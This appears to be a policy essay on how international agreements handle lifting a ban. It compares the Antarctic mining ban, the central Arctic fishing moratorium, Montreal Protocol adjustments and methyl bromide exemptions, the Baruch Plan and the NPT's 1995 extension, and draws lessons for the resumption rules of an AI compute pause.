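The Antarctic mining ban has no end date. If nobody requests a review conference in 2048, or a conference meets and agrees on nothing, the ban continues. The Australian Antarctic Division calls the belief that the ban expires in 2048 a common misconception, which comes from the review clause.

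Only the amendment procedure changes in 2048. Until then, one Consultative Party can prevent an amendment by voting against it. Afterwards, an amendment could pass with as many as six of the 26 voting against it, but any of the 26 could still block it by not ratifying. *Introducing the Protocol*, by the Antarctic conservation coalition ASOC, calls this an "extremely high bar". The governments have also shown no wish to use the procedure, and in 2016 they declared their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the ban.

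### Fixing who decides and leaving the rules open

The Protocol settles who must agree to a mining regime, in what numbers and from what date, and it bans mining until that regime exists. It does not define acceptable mining. A pause agreement could do the same for AI by keeping the compute limit in force until there were binding rules for deciding which training runs were acceptable, and by naming the states that had to ratify those rules. Governments could sign without defining safe AI, but each would know who could end the pause.

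This approach protects the parties against a pause that ends with no rules, but does much less to protect them against bad ones. A regime that let a committee approve every application would still count as an agreed means of deciding. The quality of the rules would depend on the states with a veto, just as it would if the treaty said nothing about a regime.

The right to leave under paragraph 5(b) limits the power of a holdout. Suppose 25 of the 26 states ratify a mining regime and the last one refuses. The clause lets the other 25 give notice of withdrawal after three years instead of remaining under the ban. The holdout may then prefer to ratify a regime it dislikes rather than risk other states mining outside the Protocol.

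States can use this exit only after a conference has adopted a change with the support of at least 20 of the original 26. This condition is stricter than the usual clause on "extraordinary events".

But the clause lets any party leave, including one that caused the failure. A government that wanted to mine without restrictions could vote for a regime, decline to ratify it and then give notice three years later. This is unlikely, because many other states would also have to vote for the regime. A pause agreement could prevent it by giving the right to leave only to states that had ratified the new rules.

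An AI pause would also need much shorter periods. No state can leave under paragraph 5(b) before 2053, because the review, the three-year wait and the two years' notice run one after another. The last two steps alone take five years, as long as Finke's whole pause.

### An Arctic fishing ban with a research programme

Ice covered the central Arctic Ocean all year until recently, and nobody has ever fished there commercially. In 2008 the US Congress called for a treaty to manage fishing there. The five countries with coasts on the central Arctic Ocean agreed on a declaration in 2015, and negotiations then widened to include others with large fishing fleets. Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union signed the treaty in October 2018. It entered into force on 25 June 2021. *The Central Arctic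 Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) calls the treaty a rare example of precaution in fisheries management.

Article 3, as printed in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, commits each party to let its ships fish commercially only under management measures set by a regional fisheries organisation or, as an interim step, by the parties themselves. The parties could therefore allow fishing before the initial term ends in 2037, although campaigners often describe the agreement as a ban until at least that year. One regional organisation, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, already covers part of the area and could in principle open that part under its own rules.

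Under the agreement, the parties also run a joint research programme to find out whether the area has, or will have, fish stocks that people could harvest sustainably. They must meet at least every two years to consider the results and decide whether to begin negotiating a new fisheries organisation. They may adopt interim measures for commercial fishing only after those negotiations have started and they have agreed on how to keep the stocks sustainable.

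The parties to the Arctic fishing agreement make all decisions of substance by consensus, and any party can declare a question to be one of substance. They have agreed on what to investigate and what to decide next, whereas the whaling commission promised only to review its moratorium. But any one of the Arctic parties can still stop the process at each step.

### What the scientists have found so far

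The programme has produced more plans than findings. The agreement's *Report, Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (CAOFA, 2025) covers a meeting in Tromsø in June 2025, four years after the agreement took effect. The scientific group was still developing standard methods for collecting data and preparing to meet the managers of national Arctic programmes to organise the work. It had discussed how to recognise vulnerable ecosystems in waters where there had been "little to no mapping and monitoring".

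The governments praised this as extensive progress. The group's chair stressed that the group needed more people, ships and money from the governments, and that it was looking for someone to help lead its mapping work. States have little reason to fund research that would allow fishing if they don't expect any soon. An AI pause could have the same problem if governments content with the pause also controlled the budget for the safety research needed to end it.

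Other scientists have supplied some of the evidence. ICES (2025), an intergovernmental marine science organisation, reports in its overview of the area's ecosystem that Atlantic and Pacific species are spreading northwards and that some native species depend on the sea ice. The northward spread could in time make fishing worthwhile, but it isn't proof that there are stocks large enough to fish.

### A missed deadline that costs little

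The parties also had three years to write rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches to find out whether a commercial fishery would be feasible and sustainable. They were due to adopt the rules in June 2024, according to Oceans North's *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement meeting ends with step forward for conservation* (2024), but did not. WWF, a conservation group that attends as an observer, had argued that delaying the rules was better than adopting weak ones.

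A year later, the parties still disputed many passages in the draft, including those on who should review and approve fishing plans, when a ship should stop to protect a vulnerable ecosystem, and how inspectors should board ships. They arranged another working session in Tokyo for February 2026. Shortly before the parties met in Brussels that June, WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean, a source of hope* (2026) reported that they had still not agreed.

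The only legal consequence of missing this deadline is that exploratory fishing remains forbidden. Cautious states lose nothing by waiting, so the date puts less pressure on them than the seabed deadline did.

Test runs above the compute limit, which MIRI's agreement could allow as exemptions, would raise similar questions. The Arctic parties have spent more than five years on rules for a small number of fishing trips, and no company is waiting to make them. Negotiators of a pause agreement would do better to write the rules for test runs before the pause begins.

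### Cooperation during the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted most Arctic diplomacy, and the Arctic Council, the main forum for Arctic states, greatly reduced its work. But the parties to the fishing agreement have met every year since 2022, with Russian experts at each meeting (Balton 2026, *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*). All ten parties attended the Tromsø meeting.

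Balton, who chaired the treaty negotiations, explains this by what each side gains. The United States extends its approach to managing Alaskan fisheries to the high seas and limits foreign ships there. China, Japan and South Korea gain recognition as participants in Arctic affairs. None of these benefits depends on anyone catching fish, so they give states a reason to stay in the treaty even if the ban lasts a long time.

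Balton has an interest in the treaty's reputation, but the attendance records support the claim that cooperation has continued. They are weaker evidence of whether the parties could agree on something difficult. The exploratory fishing rules are the hardest decision the parties have faced, and they missed the deadline. The disputes recorded in Tromsø were about fishing plans, ecosystems and inspections, so the war may not be why they missed it.

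### One objection can end the Arctic agreement

The Arctic agreement runs for 16 years, until June 2037. After that it continues for five years at a time unless a party objects, either in writing at least six months before the expiry date or at the last meeting before it. One objection ends the agreement for everyone. The parties would still have general duties under the law of the sea, but they would no longer be committed to keeping their ships out until management measures exist.

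| | Antarctic mining | Central Arctic fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the industry can start | A binding mining regime in force | Management measures |
| Default outcome | The ban continues indefinitely | The ban continues until 2037, then for five years at a time |
| Who can stop the parties from lifting the ban | Until 2048, any Consultative Party; afterwards, any of the original 26 | Any of the ten parties, except where an existing fisheries organisation has authority |
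| Can one state end the ban for all? | No | Yes, by objecting to an extension |
| How a state can leave | Two years' notice, once an adopted change has failed to enter into force for three years | Six months' notice at any time |

A veto protects the Antarctic mining ban. It also protects the Arctic fishing ban during each term, but can end it when the term expires. A state that wants fishing can't get the rules it likes in 2030 by threatening a veto, because a deadlock would leave the ban in place. In 2036 it can threaten to object to extending the ban, and the more cautious parties might accept looser rules to avoid having none.

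A state that wanted the fish for itself would gain more by leaving the agreement than by objecting. It could leave on six months' notice while the other nine remained bound, and its only competition would be ships from countries outside the agreement. The other nine would probably not accept this for long. Objecting makes more sense as a bargaining threat or as a way to end the whole agreement.

The easy exit may have helped to bring in states with large fishing fleets. Balton notes that the treaty does not preclude future fishing, and Koremenos's theory that end dates serve as insurance fits this case well. If an AI pause came up for renewal every five years and any party could block renewal, the rule would favour the least cautious member, as Finke's deadline would. The parties could keep the regular renewals but require several states, or a majority, to object before the pause ended.

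### Did the bans survive because few people wanted to mine or fish?

Neither ban has so far required its parties to give up much. The Arctic agreement's preamble describes commercial fishing as unlikely to become viable in the near future, and the 1988 minerals convention mentions only a "possibility" that Antarctica has minerals worth extracting. No country had to close a mine or bring home a fishing fleet, and no established industry was lobbying to reopen the areas.

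Antarctic diplomacy can stall when there is money to be made, as it has over krill, small crustaceans that companies already catch in the Southern Ocean. Heilprin (2026) reported in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* that governments ended their annual talks on Antarctic marine life in October 2026 without creating new marine reserves or revising the krill fishing rules. It was the tenth year that the talks had failed on protection, and pressure to expand the catch was growing.

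The two cases differ in their defaults as well as in the commercial interests involved. Under the Madrid Protocol, a deadlock preserves the mining ban, while in the krill talks it lets fishing continue in waters that a reserve would have closed. Some of the same governments have upheld the ban but failed to agree on such a reserve, and either difference could explain why.

Low commercial interest better explains why states agreed to the bans. It cannot explain why Antarctica ended up with a ban instead of the 1988 convention, because nobody was ready to mine under the convention either. The convention's demanding conditions for entry into force let Australia and France block it, and the Protocol's amendment rules have made the ban hard to lift.

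Nobody yet knows how well either ban would withstand strong commercial pressure. If fishing and mining both became profitable, the Arctic ban should fail first, because one government could end it. The Antarctic ban would probably remain law for longer, but some states might mine anyway. The whaling commission's three-quarters rule has preserved its moratorium, yet Japan eventually left the commission.

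An AI pause would face that pressure from its first day, because companies already sell the technology and governments value it for military and economic reasons. The polar bans are therefore weak evidence that states would keep a pause while its resumption rules remained unwritten. They are better evidence for acting early, since states found it easiest to give up an industry before anyone depended on it. For AI, this favours limiting abilities that no system has yet, although companies are already spending heavily to develop them.

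## The ozone treaties: limits changed by later vote

Under the polar treaties, one state can keep the ban in place by withholding its consent. The ozone treaties let the parties change a limit by vote, and the new limit binds even the states that voted against it. They are the closest treaty model for a body that could rewrite a compute limit, although the parties have used the procedure almost entirely to make limits stricter.

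Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the mid-1970s scientists discovered that some manufactured chemicals destroy this ozone. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation. In September 1987 they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. The first limits covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The parties have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to a November 2026 summary by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaties.

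### A first stage that restricted nothing

The Vienna Convention, Finke's model for a two-stage pause, did not limit any chemical. A government that signed in 1985 gave up nothing while it waited for the next stage, and its companies could have gone on making CFCs if the later talks had failed. Signing also did not commit it to accept whatever limits the talks produced, because the Protocol would bind only states that ratified it. The convention is good evidence that states will agree to study a danger before restricting its causes, but much weaker evidence that they would abide by a strict limit while a new organisation worked out how to remove it.

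The second stage was also easier to negotiate than resumption rules would be, because the parties needed a number for each group of chemicals, and a rough one would do at first. As adopted in 1987, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. The cut would apply unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so a divided meeting would have left it in place.

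In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states accepted terms they had not seen by agreeing that later meetings could change the treaty's limits. That procedure is a better precedent than the Vienna Convention for leaving the resumption rules of an AI pause to a later body.

### How an adjustment binds every party

The Protocol calls such a change an adjustment. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its current version, sets out the steps:

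1. Panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
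4. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the official notice of it goes out.

In practice the parties have agreed on adjustments by consensus, without using the vote available to them. Under the present voting rule, no single state can block an adjustment. An Ozone Secretariat text of the 1990 London Amendment records that the two-thirds majority once had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the largest users. A similar rule for AI would weight votes by computing power and could give the United States a veto.

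The limits on CFCs changed most. The original plan was to halve them, but adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required a cut to a quarter of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and some production for developing countries. The parties adopted the first of these changes on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Meeting of the Parties, 1990).

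A smaller adjustment in 1995 tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and served as early substitutes for them. The Montreal Protocol had capped each developed country's yearly HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the percentage to 2.8. For a country that had consumed 10,000 tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, weighted by their effect on ozone, the cap fell from 13,100 tonnes to 12,800.

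Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the other 22 were not bound by its limits.

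In a pause agreement, an adjustment could change the number of operations allowed in a training run, while a new kind of restriction, such as a cap on pretraining loss, would need an amendment. Adjustments would be most useful for lowering the compute limit as training methods improve.

### Small ways of loosening a limit

Article 2(9) refers to "adjustments and reductions", so it does not clearly rule out loosening a limit, and the parties have used it to do so on a small scale. Developed countries had to stop consuming HCFCs in 2020, but may use up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline (the historical level used to measure cuts) until 2030. At first they could use this allowance only to service existing cooling equipment. In 2018 the parties extended it to existing firefighting equipment, rocket engine manufacture and the treatment of burns, but kept the 0.5 per cent cap.

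A limit can also loosen when a country corrects its baseline. The parties approved revised figures for 11 countries in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). Nigeria's average HFC consumption for 2020 to 2022, which forms part of its baseline, rose from about 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Brazil's figure fell, and the parties found that each country had justified its request. But a country whose baseline rises, as Nigeria's did, gets a higher limit without any vote on the limit itself. An AI agreement that capped each state's chips at a share of its declared stock would have the same weakness, but a fixed limit on training runs would not.

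### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The ozone parties have come closest to deciding to resume a banned activity when granting exemptions from a ban. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. A 1997 adjustment banned its production and consumption in developed countries from 2005, and the ban reached developing countries in 2015. The Protocol exempts whatever amount the parties agree is necessary for "critical uses", but does not define that term. The parties left the terms of the exemption to their later meetings.

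The parties agreed on a test for exemptions at the 1997 meeting. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the government requesting an exemption must determine that going without the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no feasible alternative. Users must also keep the amount as low as feasible, and new production is allowed only if existing stocks are not enough.

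American growers applied to the EPA, whose biologists and economists decided what to include in the national request. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and an international committee of methyl bromide specialists then reviewed the request, and the parties voted on or agreed to an amount for a particular year. The whole process took up to three years.

For 2005 the United States asked for an exemption from the ban for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, covering 16 uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they granted 8,942 tonnes. Without a decision, the ban would have applied in full, which favoured the stricter governments. They still agreed to a large exemption, and a further decision raised it to 9,553 tonnes, or 37 per cent of the American baseline.

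In 2003 and 2004, the Protocol limited developed countries to 30 per cent of their 1991 consumption of methyl bromide. Part of the American exemption for the first year of the ban was to come from old stocks, but the permitted new production and imports still came to about 30 per cent of the 1991 level. American companies could therefore supply about as much new methyl bromide that year as the treaty had allowed the year before.

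The exemptions did shrink after that, as the figures in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) show:

| Year of use | Developed countries requested (tonnes) | Parties granted (tonnes) | American share of the grant (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
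| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 3.9 | 0 |

For 2025, the only request from a developed country was Canada's, for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery where local groundwater rules ruled out the main chemical alternatives. The exemptions covered limited periods, so growers had to keep justifying them as alternatives spread. The table leaves out the fumigation of goods for quarantine and before shipment, which the Protocol exempts without limit on quantity.

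An AI agreement could likewise grant exemptions for one training run or one year at a time, although any model trained under an exemption would remain after the exemption expired.

### What growers and manufacturers could influence

The United States started from growers' applications in preparing its requests, and the parties granted about 90 per cent of what it asked for, according to the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The requests may have been well founded, or the international review may have been lenient. American users consumed only 7,170 tonnes in 2005, about three-quarters of their exemption, which suggests that some had overstated their needs.

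The lack of public information about stocks was a bigger problem. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the entire American exemption for the following year. The EPA refused to disclose the total when it wrote the rule for 2005, because a lawsuit over its release was pending, and did not publish it until September 2006. Until then, outsiders could hardly check whether new production was necessary, because they did not know how much was already in storage. TEAP cautions, however, that private stocks may not be available to the users who need them, and that trade requires some reserve.

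Manufacturers defended the exemptions in court. According to their law firm, Wiley Rein, the Methyl Bromide Industry Panel, whose members produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States, joined a lawsuit on the EPA's side. Congress had also given the industry more time by moving the end of American production from 2001 to 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Congress also forbade the EPA to set a stricter schedule than the Protocol's, even though the Protocol lets any party go further.

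Most of this influence came through national politics and control of information, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. There is less evidence that companies controlled the international committee. Its members disclose their interests and decide by consensus, and it has recommended smaller amounts where it considered alternatives feasible. American growers obtained exemptions from 2005 through 2016, but not permanent ones.

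### Why an American court would not enforce the conditions

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the EPA's rule for 2005. It argued that the agency had allowed the maximum new production without subtracting existing stocks, had let other users draw on those stocks, and had not checked whether growers could manage with less. An expert for the group estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and over 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

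The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the challenge in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that the parties' decisions on exemptions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, which implements the Protocol in the United States, and that federal courts could not enforce them. They called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree". It contained no details for the later decisions to interpret, so those decisions filled a gap in the treaty instead of explaining its words. The court regarded them as political commitments, which other governments could enforce only through negotiation.

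The D.C. Circuit also warned that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because an international meeting would then make American law without Congress or change a treaty without the Senate. It avoided those questions by reading the statute narrowly. Cotter (2008) argued in the *Wisconsin International Law Journal* that the ruling itself violated the separation of powers.

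Adjustments have more legal force in the United States than the parties' ordinary decisions, because Congress included adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol. The 2005 ban was an adjustment, so it was part of that law, but the conditions on the exemptions were not, because they came from ordinary decisions. The EPA followed the quantities the parties had approved but treated the conditions only as encouragement.

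Resumption rules could come to differ between countries in the same way. Suppose a later body raised the compute limit tenfold on condition that developers first passed a security inspection. If American law recognised the higher limit but not the condition, American companies could use that limit without an inspection, while competitors in countries whose courts enforced the condition could not.

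Congress could prevent this by banning any training run above the original limit until a national regulator certified that the developer had met the body's current conditions. That might raise the constitutional questions the court avoided. Congress could instead approve each set of conditions separately, but that would give it a veto over resumption that the treaty did not mention. The parties would need to settle this before the pause began, and other members would have to examine American law as carefully as the treaty.

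### Substitutes, money and trade

The parties to the ozone treaties found it easier to tighten their limits because manufacturers could offer other products. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. A ban also created a market for the substitutes that large chemical companies were developing. AI companies might sell safer or more specialised systems during a pause, but these would be only partial substitutes if customers and governments want greater general capability. A company that expected to lead its competitors would also have less to gain from a common limit than DuPont had.

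Developing countries replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses of methyl bromide by the 2015 deadline, largely through projects paid for by the Protocol's fund and other donors. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

The parties can also restrict trade with a member that breaks the limits. In November 2025 they suspended all trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which had promised to end production in 2023 but reported making 24.77 tonnes that year, weighted by their effect on ozone. An AI agreement could similarly cut off the supply of chips, but this would have little effect on a country that made its own or had already stored enough.

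### Tighter rules and looser rules

A state outvoted on a tighter limit has to give up something at home. This may be expensive, but it can estimate the cost, find substitutes or ask for money. A state outvoted on a looser limit may keep its own companies under the old one, as the Montreal Protocol expressly allows, but that doesn't protect it from what other countries' companies do. A cautious government that continued its own AI pause would still face the risk of another country losing control of a more capable model.

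States might therefore accept majority votes to lower a compute limit but insist on a veto over raising it. The Montreal Protocol uses the same procedure to tighten and loosen limits. This caused little trouble because few governments wanted to bring back a chemical that industry had already replaced, but many would want to raise a compute limit during an AI pause.

Requiring more votes to loosen the limit than to tighten it would make it harder to loosen by mistake, but could also make states reluctant to tighten it. If ten votes out of fifteen could lower the limit but raising it took all fifteen, one state could keep any reduction in place permanently. Governments that expected this would hesitate to lower the limit even when a new training method made a reduction urgent. The parties could instead let each reduction expire after a year or two unless a two-thirds majority renewed it, which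 would let more than a third of the members end it.

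## Nuclear agreements that left the decisive step for later

The ozone parties accepted a voting procedure before they knew what limits it would produce, but none of them had to trust a rival with its survival. Two nuclear negotiations came closer to requiring that kind of trust. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs at some later stage, once an international authority controlled the means of making them, but the offer came to nothing. In 1968 the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) left the treaty's duration to a conference to be held 25 years after it took effect. That conference made the treaty permanent and also produced promises that its members still argue about.

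### Bombs last

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, when no other country had the bomb. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and there were punishments for violations, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about producing atomic energy.

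Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace this order to a November 1945 memorandum by Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research. Under Bush's plan, governments would first exchange basic science, then admit inspectors and share more practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A State Department version the following month allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. This would have kept one unfinished task from delaying the rest, but it also weakened the assurance that each side had done its part before the other moved.

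Baruch based his plan on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which proposed spreading the authority's reactors and factories among many countries, so that if the authority broke up, no state could seize far more than the others. An AI agreement could distribute supervised data centres in the same way. In 1946, however, this balance would have existed only after the United States had handed over its own plants and bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had little protection in the early stages.

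### What the stages left open

Baruch wanted the authority's charter either to fix the stages or to set out how to move from one to the next. He gave no dates. American bomb production would stop when an "adequate" system of control was in effective operation, but he did not say how anyone would judge whether it was adequate.

The likely order of the steps was also a problem. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process after the early stages without losing much. They quote Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who made the same criticism in 1946 by comparing the talks to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards,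 American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

The United States could also have halted the transfer of its bombs at any point, whereas the Soviet Union could not have taken back the locations of its mines once it had revealed them. States that register their chips and data centres at the start of an AI pause would run a similar risk of giving away information they could not take back. They could reduce that risk by exchanging their lists on the same day, though a state with more to hide would still reveal more.

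### Who would decide that a stage was complete

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) recommended that the treaty contain a schedule for the whole transition, and that the Commission itself decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin.

The Commission consisted of the 11 members of the Security Council and Canada, and it decided by a majority of its members, with no vetoes. If the treaty had kept this rule for the stages, seven votes would have been enough. The Soviet Union could usually have counted on its own vote and Poland's. The Commission's membership also changed as countries joined and left the Security Council, so no government could know who would judge the last stage.

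A majority of the Commission might have ruled against the United States too, by declaring the controls complete and calling on it to give up its bombs. But the United States would still have held the bombs and could have refused. A later body that could set a compute limit without controlling any chips would have the same problem, because the chips' owners could refuse to comply.

### The veto on punishment

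Baruch put most of his effort into a different vote, the Security Council's vote on sanctions. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block sanctions, including sanctions against itself. He insisted that no state should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic treaty.

His main reason was that a violator with a veto could finish its bomb while the Council did nothing. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant belonging to the authority could do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

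The veto was the main legal protection for the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. The Commission also noted in its report that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which does not require the Security Council's permission. Removing the veto would therefore have given the United States little it did not already have, while making agreement much harder.

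An AI agreement would need to distinguish a veto over penalties, which protects a state that has broken the rules, from a veto over resumption, which protects a state that has kept them and fears what the others will do next. A great power might give up its veto over penalties if it could keep the one over resumption.

### The Soviet proposal to ban the bomb first

Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would agree not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would make sure states kept the agreement.

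| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Create the authority and survey raw materials | Ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After controls are working, with no date | Within three months of entry into force |
| Veto over punishment | Abolished | Kept |
| What the side that moves first risks | The Soviet Union reveals its resources and the United States keeps its bombs | The United States disarms and the Soviet Union builds a bomb in secret |

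The Soviet government made some concessions on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's archive, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make some decisions by majority vote, but he still wanted the ban to come first and the veto to stay.

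### Ten votes to none

The Commission adopted its report, including the American recommendations, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote as a triumph for Baruch and described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement.

This was too hopeful. At the same meeting, Gromyko asked to go through the American proposals item by item and to prepare a separate treaty banning the weapons without delay. The vote also created no obligations, because the report was only advice to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had spent months winning the support of countries that were American allies or could not build a bomb soon. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. Debate continued into 1948, but the plan was a "dead letter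 by early 1947", according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Did either side want an agreement?

Even two sincere governments might have failed, because each had good reason not to go first. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

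Historians disagree about how sincere the governments were. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Truman administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and that both sides carried on mainly for propaganda. They cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. But they see every sign that the experts behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed it could work. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control.

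The evidence against Stalin's sincerity is stronger. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's cables show close attention to the talks but no belief that an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

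The order of steps each side proposed is weak evidence of its motives, because a government would ask its rival to move first whether it feared being cheated or wanted the talks to fail. A better test would have been an offer that exposed both sides to a similar risk at the same time, such as closing one American bomb factory on the day inspectors entered the first Soviet mine. Neither government's plan included such an exchange.

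Many American officials also overestimated how long their advantage would last. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant had put the lead at three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were nearly right, since the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. But General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, and many others in government thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for quick success. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to trade it away. The leader in AI could make the same mistake and postpone an agreement until it had much less to offer.

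### A treaty that left its duration open

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them for the time being, while all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no date for it. The treaty therefore postponed the nuclear states' main contribution, much as Baruch's plan had.

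The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the non-nuclear states' promise to be permanent, so their joint 1967 draft gave the treaty unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany were among the states that objected, because they could not know whether the nuclear powers would disarm, whether the American commitment to defend Europe would last, or whether inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that did not give notice.

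Under the compromise, Article X(2), a conference would decide twenty-five years after entry into force whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of the parties would make the decision, which would bind them all.

States that joined in 1970 thus accepted a decision they could not foresee, but its scope was narrow. The conference could choose only how long the treaty would last, and could not change anyone's duties or end the treaty at once. A state knew it would be bound for at least 25 years and perhaps forever. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, the Soviet Union would not have known when the United States had to disarm or who would decide. Article X(2) does have one serious gap, because it does not specify what happens if no option wins a majority.

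### The options in 1995

When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the parties had three choices:

- **Indefinite extension.** The treaty would become permanent, and the parties would never need to vote on its duration again.
- **One fixed period.** The treaty would continue for a set number of years and then end.
- **A series of fixed periods.** The treaty would continue from one period to the next, perhaps with a new decision each time.

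The United States, Russia and most European countries wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states favoured rolling 25-year extensions, so that the nuclear powers would have to account for their progress on disarmament before each renewal.

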